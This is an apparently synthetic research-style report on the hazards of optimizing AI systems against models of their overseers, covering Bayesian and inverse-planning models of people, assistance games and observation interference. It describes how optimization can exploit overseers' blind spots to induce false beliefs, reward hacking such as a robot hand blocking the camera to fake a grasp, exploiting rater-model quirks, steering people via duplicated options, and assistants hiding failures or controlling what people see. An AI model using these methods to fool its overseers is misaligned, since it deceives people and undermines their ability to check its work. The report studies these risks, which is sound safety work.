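# Hazards of Optimizing an AI System Against an Explicit Cognitive Model of Its Overseer

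## What it means to optimize against a model of an overseer

An overseer is a person whose judgement, feedback or choices guide or check an AI system. An overseer model is a computer program that predicts what that person will perceive, believe, choose or approve. Such models are useful because a system that can predict what people want, or how they will read a message, can serve them better without stopping to ask at every step. But an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches possible outputs for the one with the best score, can also use predicted approval as the score. It then returns the output with the highest predicted approval, whether or not that output is good.

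In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a city that asks an AI system to design its mass transit and has people inspect the design before it is built. If the system used only knowledge of transit, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it also used a model of what people approve, passing inspection is weaker evidence, because the system was already searching for a design that would pass. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, where a higher score reveals less about what the student knows. They concede that a system without any model of people is hard to use, since human preferences are a main source of information about what behaviour is useful.

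### Bayes' rule and the thermometer

Many overseer models treat a person as someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The person starts with a prior, which is how probable each possible state of the world seemed beforehand, and then observes something. For each possible state, the rule multiplies the prior probability by the probability of making that observation if the state were real. Rescaled to add up to one, the products form the posterior, which is the revised belief:

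p(state | observation) ∝ p(observation | state) × p(state)

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, so about two days in three fall between 65 and 75. An old thermometer adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. One hot day it reads 100, and its owner has to estimate the actual temperature.

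When both spreads follow the bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average. The weight on the reading is the variance of the prior (5², or 25) divided by the sum of the two variances (25 + 4, or 29):

belief = 70 + (25/29) × (reading − 70)

After a reading of 100, the owner therefore believes the temperature is about 95.9 degrees. The estimate is lower than the reading because 100-degree days are so rare that part of the reading is probably error.

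The second question is what the thermometer would have to show for the owner to believe that the temperature is 100. Chandra and colleagues call this an "inverse inverse problem" because the owner works back from the reading to the temperature, and the new search works back from the desired belief to the reading. Algebra gives the answer, 104.8, but the example is meant to show that a computer can find it without algebra, by following a gradient.

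A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each adjustable quantity in an output increases. Here the reading is the only adjustable quantity, and raising it by one degree raises the belief by 25/29 of a degree, or about 0.86. Chandra and colleagues score a reading by the squared difference between the resulting belief and 100, so a lower score is better. If the search starts at a reading of 100, the belief is 4.1 degrees too low and the gradient is about −7.1, so raising the reading lowers the score. With a step size of 0.1, the optimizer raises the reading by 0.71 degrees, recomputes the belief and steps again. Each step removes about 15% of the remaining distance. After 100 steps, their program reached a reading of 104.80379. The program estimates beliefs from random samples, which probably explains the extra decimals.

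All this assumes that the model has the owner's prior right. Suppose that the real owner has seen more changeable summers and has a prior with a standard deviation of 10. The weight on the reading is now 100/104, and the optimized reading produces a belief of

70 + (100/104) × 34.8 ≈ 103.5

The optimizer aimed for a belief of 100 and missed by three and a half degrees. A reading of 101.2 would have produced that belief in this owner. The calculation doesn't reveal the miss, because the optimizer compares its target with the modelled owner's belief, which is exactly 100. The miss also grows as the target becomes more extreme. To produce a belief of 130 in the modelled owner, the optimizer selects a reading of 139.6, and the real owner ends up at 136.9, twice as far from the target.

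If the day was actually an ordinary 70 degrees, both owners hold a badly false belief. Their reasoning works for a thermometer with random errors but fails when somebody has chosen the reading. The model's mistaken prior made the deception less accurate but did not prevent it.

### Sampling a person and differentiating a model

A system with no model of its overseer can still learn what the overseer likes by producing outputs and recording the reactions. In an intermediate case, the system fits a predictor to people's reactions and then learns by trial and error which behaviour the predictor scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained this way to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. Their mistaken approval trained the predictor to score this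 behaviour highly, which reinforced it in the robot. OpenAI dealt with this particular trick by adding visual cues to the scene. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is less hopeful about such repairs. It argues that training on feedback makes the evaluator the target of optimization, and that retraining after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent unforeseen ones.

Sampling is slow, however, and it gets slower as the number of adjustable quantities rises. A colour picture 512 pixels on each side consists of 786,432 numbers. To estimate a gradient by trial, an optimizer has to nudge each number separately and observe the effect, which takes 786,433 evaluations, including one of the unchanged picture. A person who took ten seconds to judge each picture would need about three months, working day and night, for a single optimization step. Most of the nudges would also be too small for the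 person to notice.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) compares this effort with that of differentiating a program. If a program computes the score, reverse-mode automatic differentiation runs it once forwards, then works back through its operations to calculate how much each one contributed to the result. Finding the whole gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation in one ordinary run, however many inputs there are. Developers train neural networks this way. The technique needs a program to work back through, so it cannot be used when the score comes from a physical measurement, such as a recording of a real person's reactions. Measured scores also usually contain errors.

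Practical sampling methods improve on nudging one number at a time, but they still fall far short of methods that use gradients. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) reports that the best gradient-based methods outperform the best gradient-free ones by a factor roughly equal to the number of adjustable quantities, at least for one standard class of smooth problems. In some other settings, the factor is closer to the square root of that number.

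An overseer model avoids both difficulties. It responds at computer speed, so even an optimizer that only samples can query it many thousands of times. If the model is differentiable, the optimizer can also use its gradient, which this report calls gradient access. Gradient access requires a model whose response changes smoothly. The programming language that Chandra and colleagues built could not yet handle an either-or judgement, such as whether a drawing shows a vase or two faces.

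Kumar and Garrabrant argue that people who reject flawed designs and then repair the system that made them are also unintentionally selecting for designs that fool them. They consider this outer loop a weaker pressure than an inner search that uses a model of people while composing the design, because the inner search uses the model far more often.

Some measurements of the difference come from image generators. Developers tune these systems to raise the score given by a rater model, a neural network fitted to people's judgements of pictures. A rater model is cruder than a cognitive model because it predicts approval without describing how a person perceives or reasons, but the search works the same way. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that differentiating through a model of aesthetic quality raised its scores more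 than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method that only sampled them. The pictures improved at first but later became near copies of one another, all with high scores.

It is less certain that gradients lead a search further astray than sampling does. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, found that a gradient method called ReFL reached 1.290 on the rater model, against 0.845 for their own sampling method. Yet in human preference ReFL came fourth of five methods and the sampling method came first. They suspect that direct access to the gradients is to blame. The results of Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, point to a different explanation:

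| Method | Computing time (GPU-hours) | Rater model's score | Pictures people rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL (gradient) | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV (gradient) | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (sampling) | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |

Here the sampling method did about as much damage as the gradient methods but took at least twenty times as long. Neither comparison is neutral, since each group was promoting its own method and wrote its own versions of the gradient methods. The time saved also varies. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gradient methods took seven to eight hours and the sampling method took twelve. The safer reading is that gradients make the search faster, sometimes much faster, and that the damage comes from optimizing hard against the rater model with either kind of method.

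### Blind spots and model artifacts

Researchers in image recognition had already used gradients to look for errors in models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely perceptible changes to pictures, chosen to maximize a network's error, made the network misclassify them. The same changes could mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a fast way to make them. In a typical case, anyone would still call the picture a panda, but the network labels it as something else. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that the weakness persists.

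Chandra and colleagues apply this recipe to models of people. They search for an image that leads a small Bayesian model of human vision to a confident, wrong conclusion, hoping that human viewers will reach it too. This works only some of the time. A blind spot is an error that the real person makes on a given input, while a model artifact is a response that the overseer model gives but the real person does not. In the thermometer example with the wider prior, the owner's false belief that the day is very hot is a blind spot, and the model's belief that it is exactly 100 degrees is an artifact.

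The person and the model make some of the same errors. Chandra and colleagues generated pictures of tables and coloured erasers that misled both the model and human viewers, though the viewers differed in the colours they saw.

Others belong to the model alone. Shen and colleagues report that one common image-rater model gives higher scores to reddish pictures, another to purple ones and a third to overexposed ones. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat exploiting such quirks as a form of adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture raise its score steeply without improving it. In their training runs, quality fell as the score surface became steeper (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67), although they measured quality with two other rater models, not with people.

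The difference between an artifact and a blind spot can be a matter of degree. Chandra and colleagues accepted the prevailing view that adversarial examples for neural networks do not fool people, apart from weak effects such as errors on pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, published in 2023, reports that the influence on people is small but persists with longer viewing. In one experiment, people gave the answer that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network.

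People also make errors that the model does not. In unusual lighting, the face-perception model of Chandra and colleagues recovered facial expressions more reliably than people do. The researchers count these cases as missed opportunities for illusions, because a search that relies on the model has nothing to guide it to them.

Optimization can find both the errors a model shares with its overseer and the artifacts that exist only in the model. A shared error is the most direct threat to oversight, because the overseer approves a bad output and has no reason to look again. An artifact mostly spoils the output. The person sees a garish purple picture and rejects it, but that protection works only while somebody is looking, and during training the model often replaces the person. A more accurate overseer model would have fewer artifacts, but it might reproduce more of the person's real errors,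 which optimization could then find. Optimization isn't particularly likely to find human errors that the model lacks, but developers can't use the model to detect them either, and these errors can still enter the model later if developers refit it to people's mistaken reactions.

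## Modelling people as rational agents

The thermometer owner only had to form a belief, but overseers also make choices, such as which of two designs to approve. Many cognitive models predict choices by assuming that people do roughly what serves their goals. Such a model calculates the probable action from a goal. It can also use Bayes' rule to infer the probable goal from an observed action, which is called inverse planning.

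The same equations can therefore describe either how a person acts or how an onlooker works out what somebody else wants. Most of the published tests examine how onlookers do this.

### From a goal to an action and back

In this model, a state describes the whole situation, including where the person is standing. An action leads from one state to another, and a goal is a state the person wants to reach. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives each action a small penalty until the person reaches the goal. Standing still carries the same penalty as taking a step, so a rational person takes the shortest route without pausing.

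Suppose a person stands in a corridor, with a café three steps to the left and a library three steps to the right. The person can step left, step right or stay, and each action costs 1. The value of an action for a given goal, written Q, is minus the total cost of taking that action and then walking straight to the goal. For the café, stepping left has a Q of −3, staying has −4 and stepping right has −5. For the library, the values for left and right are swapped.

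A perfectly rational person would always choose the action with the highest Q. Boltzmann rationality assumes only that better actions are more probable:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At zero, all actions are equally probable, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. An onlooker who sees one step to the left, and who considered both goals equally probable beforehand, can now apply Bayes' rule:

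| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of stepping left if the goal is the café | 0.507 | 0.867 |
| Probability of stepping left if the goal is the library | 0.186 | 0.016 |
| Probability that the goal is the café, after one step left | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Each entry in the last row is the first number in its column divided by the sum of the first two. The same step is much stronger evidence about a careful walker than about a careless one.

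If the person now steps back to the right, the probability that the café is their goal returns to 0.5 at either value of β, because they have made one good move and one bad move whichever goal is the real one. A human onlooker would more likely think the person had changed their mind.

The exponential also makes the prediction smooth. With two options, the probability p of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))), which rises at the rate βp(1 − p) as Q₁ increases. An optimizer with gradient access can therefore calculate how much making an option slightly more attractive would raise the predicted chance of approval.

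### Tests with moving figures

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people a dot moving through simple mazes and told them it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

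The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of three inverse planning models and of a simple rule based only on the latest movement. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings.

| Assumption about the alien | Goal judged during the movement (16 people) | Goal judged afterwards (16 people) | Route predicted (23 people) |
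|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule came close to the highest correlations in the first two experiments, so the better evidence for inverse planning comes from a few trials in which the two approaches make different predictions. In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the alien and the goals. When the alien walked around the wall, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule gave both goals about the same probability because the latest movement was equally consistent with each.

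No single model fitted the ratings best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they see in an experiment. In support, they found that the best-fitting model in each experiment also gave the highest probability to the movements shown. The fitted β for these models was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, so the results don't supply a value that a designer could use for a new task.

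### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

The maze models assume that the moving figure knows everything about its surroundings. Bayesian theory of mind drops this assumption and infers what the figure believes as well as what it wants. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the example of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student walks past the Korean truck to look around the corner of a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

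The model reaches the same conclusion in three steps. It works out what the student can see from each position, revises the student's beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then applies the Boltzmann rule to the student's choice of action, given those beliefs and desires. Inference runs the steps backwards:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

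The percept is what the student sees. An observer has to infer the student's beliefs and desires together, because the detour makes sense only if the student wants a particular truck and thinks it might be around the corner.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched scenes of this kind and rated the figure's desires and initial beliefs. Across 73 scenes, the model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the figure always knew the truth had a correlation of 0.72 for desires but almost no correlation for beliefs (−0.02). A formula based only on movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

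The second experiment was a harder test because the 176 participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The model's correlation with the average judgements was again 0.91, and none of the simpler alternatives exceeded 0.63.

Two details weaken the first result. The scenes fell into seven basic types, and the model's success in predicting people's ratings of desires came from differences between the types. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The researchers also excluded five scenes because the figure's movements did not fit a rational agent, so the correlations don't cover how people interpret irrational behaviour.

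### Planners that stop early and people who give in

Boltzmann noise affects each action separately, as if people occasionally slipped, but many human mistakes come from flawed plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks ahead for a limited time, carries out the partial plan, then plans again.

The model draws a search budget at random, with moderate budgets the most common. It explores possible moves until the budget runs out, usually favouring those that seem to lead towards the goal, and then follows the path to a promising state. The randomness in the search still comes from an exponential rule, but the rule now governs which possibilities the person considers. To infer a goal, the program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As it observes new moves, it extends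 the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that match those moves.

The test used a game where a figure needs keys to open the doors between it and three gems. Some figures turned back for a key they had missed, while others used up a key too soon and could no longer reach their gem. Eight people judged which gem the figure was trying to reach along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The limited planner's inferences correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model.

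On one path, for example, the figure picked up a key, went on and then turned back for a second one. People quickly changed their minds about which gem it wanted, but the Boltzmann model still favoured the old answer. Boltzmann noise makes undoing a step fairly probable, so the model treats turning back as only weak evidence about the goal, much as in the corridor.

This was a pilot study with only eight people. The Boltzmann model also assumed a fixed goal, an assumption that had already done poorly in the maze experiments, so the gap may overstate the benefit of modelling limited planning. The Boltzmann rule is compatible with limited planning. The model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies the rule to actions but calculates their values with a limited search.

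Other mistakes come from false beliefs or from preferences that change as a temptation gets closer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model both in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. For temptation they use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait the extra day for $110, though by day 30 that preference has reversed.

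People may or may not foresee the flip. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café and gives in to temptation when she passes a donut shop. Beth has the same tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route. Boltzmann rationality can explain Alice's path only as a random error. The richer model keeps the Boltzmann rule but applies it to these distorted values, so only the remaining variation counts as noise.

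The evidence that people reason about others in this way is mixed. The 120 participants who knew that the figure usually chose the vegetarian café rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 71 participants, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations, which more often involved false beliefs or simple preferences. In a third experiment, the figure ate donuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the figure preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed, but that was 27 of 50 people, too close to an even split to show much.

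### Models built by language models

Researchers wrote each of these models by hand for one small world. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do much of this work. Given a story and a question about someone's mental state, the language model identifies what the person did and what was observable, selects which hidden quantities to include, such as a belief or a goal, and suggests a few possible values for each. It also estimates the probabilities that link these variables, including how likely the person would be to take an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule. This is still inverse planning, but it doesn't need an explicit Q or β.

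If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another hidden quantity or includes earlier parts of the story. It scores each model by its certainty, minus a small penalty for complexity. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model left out her actions and gave both answers a probability of 50%. It scored −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so the system added her goal and actions.

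This score rewards confidence. At the first model's level of complexity, even an incorrect answer would pass the threshold once its probability reached about 64%.

AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct across five sets of test questions. GPT-4o, the language model it ran on, scored 63.4% on its own, and a version of AutoToM with hand-specified models scored 82.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so AutoToM's advantage over the language model alone may be smaller or absent with current models.

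A second system keeps the structure of the Bayesian model fixed and improves the language model's estimates of what a person would do. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small language model on simulated household behaviour and used the resulting change in its predictions to adjust those of much larger models. The system scored 81.3% on questions about videos of characters searching for household objects, compared with 75.5% for AutoToM and 93.0% for people.

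These scores measure agreement with an answer key, but an overseer model has to agree with the overseer. A system that answered every question correctly would disagree with people on the 7% they got wrong, so it would miss the blind spots that an overseer model should reproduce. AutoToM would also be hard to differentiate, because it generates its hypotheses in words and calls the language model many times, but an optimizer could still query it repeatedly instead of using gradients.

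### Judging others and acting oneself

The maze and food-truck experiments and most of the bounded-planner tests support the claim that people interpret others as roughly rational. The evidence is good for simple movements towards visible goals. Several versions of the model predict average judgements closely, and removing their assumptions about cost or belief usually makes the predictions worse. It is less clear how far the result extends, because many of the participants came from one university's subject pool and the figures were dots and triangles. Averaging also hides differences between individuals, which matters because an overseer may be a single person.

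The claim that people themselves act this way needs different evidence, and there is less of it here. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a treasure hunt. Players needed an amulet but didn't know which of several wizards had it. At each turn they could pay a small cost to watch another player, who did know, or pay more to move. A rational model compared the expected cost of watching first with that of exploring alone.

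Across 54 versions of the game, the number of turns the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the average number people spent. Two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.80, so there was little room to predict the average better. People watched slightly longer than the model, perhaps to check that the other player's last move wasn't a mistake. The researchers excluded 16 of their 222 recruits for finishing with a score below zero, which probably removed some of the least efficient players and made the sample look more rational.

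Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried to infer goals from the moves of five real players. Three quarters of the way through each path, their program's best guess was correct 79% of the time in the game with gems (33% by chance) and 73% in a word-building game (20% by chance). The limited planner was therefore a useful approximation, although a program can identify somebody's goal without predicting each move accurately.

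A large body of psychological research on irrational choices counts against this. Evans and colleagues draw on it to argue that people deviate from rationality systematically, because of persistent false beliefs, poor planning, temptation and the way a choice is framed. Unlike Boltzmann noise, a systematic bias doesn't average out over many choices. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A Boltzmann model with a well-chosen value for cigarettes could predict this behaviour accurately and still misrepresent what the person wants.

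The Boltzmann rule also predicts that duplicating an option makes people more likely to choose it. If a café and a donut shop have the same value, the rule predicts that a person will visit each half the time. If an identical second donut shop opens, the predicted share for donuts rises to two thirds, even though the person's tastes haven't changed. An optimizer could exploit this to steer the modelled overseer towards a particular option by offering several near copies of it.

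In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Walking to food is an ancient task, and people may be good both at doing it efficiently and at interpreting others who do it. They may then expect the same rationality where people plan poorly, which would explain why experiments on irrational choice are so surprising. If so, an overseer model based on rational agents should be most reliable when a person watches a robot move and infers its goal. There is much weaker support for using it to predict which of two long policy proposals the same person will approve.

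## How an assistant uses a model of the person it serves

The people in the inverse planning experiments only had to judge what someone wanted. An assistant also has to act on its judgment, and its actions affect what the person sees and does next.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game for this situation, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both players start out knowing how probable each value is. At every step, both observe the situation, choose an action, collect the reward and see what the other did.

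The robot therefore has no goal of its own, and it doesn't copy the person's desires. If somebody wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

In the researchers' example, the two players make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot expects the person to make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If the person does, the robot's average estimate of θ falls to 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

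A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples reduces the value of the person's own output by 0.02, but it leads the robot to make a mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. People therefore have a reason to teach the robot through their actions. A robot that assumed they were only making supplies would wrongly conclude that θ was exactly 0.5, though that mistake is harmless here because the mixed batch is still the right choice. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

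Finding the best strategy for both players at once is difficult. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for playing such a game repeatedly. Over many rounds, the players approach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned, and the researchers prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The method also requires the person to learn and act in a prescribed way, which real people are unlikely to do. Designers of working assistants usually fix a model of the person instead, so only the assistant's actions remain to be planned.

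### Decoding and predicting

The assistant uses its fixed model of the person for decoding and predicting. In decoding, it infers the person's goals from their behaviour, as in inverse planning. In predicting, it estimates how the person will respond to each action it might take. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022), a review, lists both uses and notes that designers can use predicted responses to steer people towards an intended outcome.

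If b(θ) is the assistant's belief after decoding, and h is the person's response, the expected value of an assistant's action a is:

value(a) = sum over θ and h of b(θ) × P(h | a, θ) × R(a, h; θ)

The assistant's action affects both the reward R and the probability of each response by the person. The assistant can therefore raise the value by doing something useful itself or by changing what the person does, including by changing their beliefs.

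An assistant's model of a person determines whether it can plan to influence that person's behavior. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) compares several models of a driver near a robot car. In one, the driver expects the car to hold a constant speed, so changing the car's plan doesn't change the predicted response. In another, the driver responds optimally to whatever the car plans, and the planner can take advantage of that response.

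*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a car that brakes in front of a human driver to find out how fast the driver would like to go. A car that only observed would detect the driver following at the car's speed and infer that the driver wanted to go that fast.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea. Its robot looks for situations where people with different goals would act differently. The middle of the corridor between the café and the library is one, because the person's next step is likely to reveal their destination. The robot simulates sequences of its own and the person's actions, then chooses a move that balances making progress on the task against leading the person to a revealing choice. In a shared cooking task, it identified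 the intended meal earlier than the methods it was compared with. The approach also works in hide-and-seek, where the robot is trying to catch the person, so it doesn't depend on the robot helping the person.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use a model of the person in both ways in a much larger game, where an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the design. One output of the assistant's neural network predicts the finished house, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible futures. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

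The researchers tried eight models of the player. The two that only maximized reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models trained to imitate recordings of five players predicted actions much better, and the final assistant learned with a model that combined imitation and planning. The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

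### An assistant that interprets words and actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built on inverse planning. In one test, a two-player version of the game with keys, doors and gems, the person might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and CLIPS has to work out which one they need.

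It assumes that the person has planned what both players should do and follows this joint plan with Boltzmann noise. The person may also say part of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan and lists short commands that would express parts of it. A language model then estimates how likely the person's exact words would be for each command. CLIPS combines the evidence by Bayes' rule:

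P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The assistant doesn't count its own past actions as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still might infer that the person's goal required no help.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. It chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which is useful whichever gem the person wants.

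Across 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only words and 0.31 using only actions. Its inferences about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 100 participants, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. The other methods needed plans 26% to 68% longer. However, the person being helped was simulated and followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumed. The experiment supports CLIPS as a model of how people interpret requests, but it doesn't show how well real people would work with it.

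CLIPS has no reason to ask questions because its planning method doesn't account for what its actions could reveal about the goal. The researchers suggest adding the ability to ask questions, which would make CLIPS more useful when a request is unclear. But to choose a good question, an assistant has to predict the answers, and it could then also choose its wording to influence them.

### Making a slow cognitive model fast

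CLIPS can compute its plans during the task because its test worlds are small. More detailed cognitive models are often simulators, which generate behaviour but provide no formula for the probability of what a person did. One such model simulates where people look when they search a drop-down menu. Its simulated user learns an efficient search strategy by trial and error, subject to limits such as the time each glance takes and how well the user remembers the menu.

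Fitting a simulator to one person requires running it many times with different settings. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) cites earlier work on the menu model in which a single fit took at least 700 hours of processor time. The paper replaces the simulator with a surrogate, a neural network that learns to imitate it. During training, the network is given part of a simulated user's behaviour and predicts the rest. One half of the network converts the observed behaviour into a short numerical description of the user, which the other half uses to predict the next action.

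The computationally intensive simulations take place before anyone uses the assistant, so adapting to a new user requires only one pass through the network, with no further training. The drawback is that the surrogate's description of a user doesn't translate directly into psychological quantities such as memory or glance time.

After watching one search, the surrogate was 95.3% accurate. The original simulator scored 97.0% when given the user's true settings. A prediction based on the average user scored 92.1%, which means much of the behaviour was predictable without knowing the individual. Hämäläinen and colleagues also trained a surrogate on a faulty simulator that misdirected about 35% of glances at random, and that surrogate was still 85% to 87% accurate. They did not test systematic biases, which are harder to average out.

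They then built an assistant for a main menu with eight submenus. If the user fails to find an item in the first submenu they open, the assistant predicts which submenu they would choose if they had seen the whole main menu, and highlights it. The modelling for each suggestion took about 8.5 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the roughly 300 milliseconds between a user's actions. Average search time fell from 4.77 to 2.59 seconds. With an assistant that was given the target, it was 2.58 seconds.

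These users were also simulated, and the researchers assumed that the highlight draws the user's next glance and makes the item seem one level more relevant. The 46% saving therefore depends partly on an assumption that the study did not test on people.

The surrogate is also differentiable. The menu assistant chooses its suggestions by a simple rule, without gradients, but another optimizer could use gradients to adjust any input it controls, such as an item's apparent relevance, until the predicted user selects that item. The optimizer would then be optimizing against a surrogate that imitates a simulation of a person, and errors in either the surrogate or the simulation could produce model artifacts.

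### Hiding information for the person's benefit

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants, not on their feedback. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that such an assistant can still have reasons to control what the person sees, even though it fully shares the person's goals. Unlike in the original game, each player in their version may see only part of the situation.

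An assistant that shares a person's goals often has reason to be open with them. In one example, an assistant installs some software and succeeds half the time, but the system isn't recording the result. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a record, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns on recording, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas one trained to win approval might hide them.

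Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person strictly more information. One observation contains more information than another if someone who doesn't know the true situation could produce the second from the first, but not the reverse. For example, an assistant that deletes entries from a list gives the person less information, since anyone with the full list could delete those entries themselves.

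They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference and still form well-calibrated beliefs. Few users will know an assistant's policy that well.

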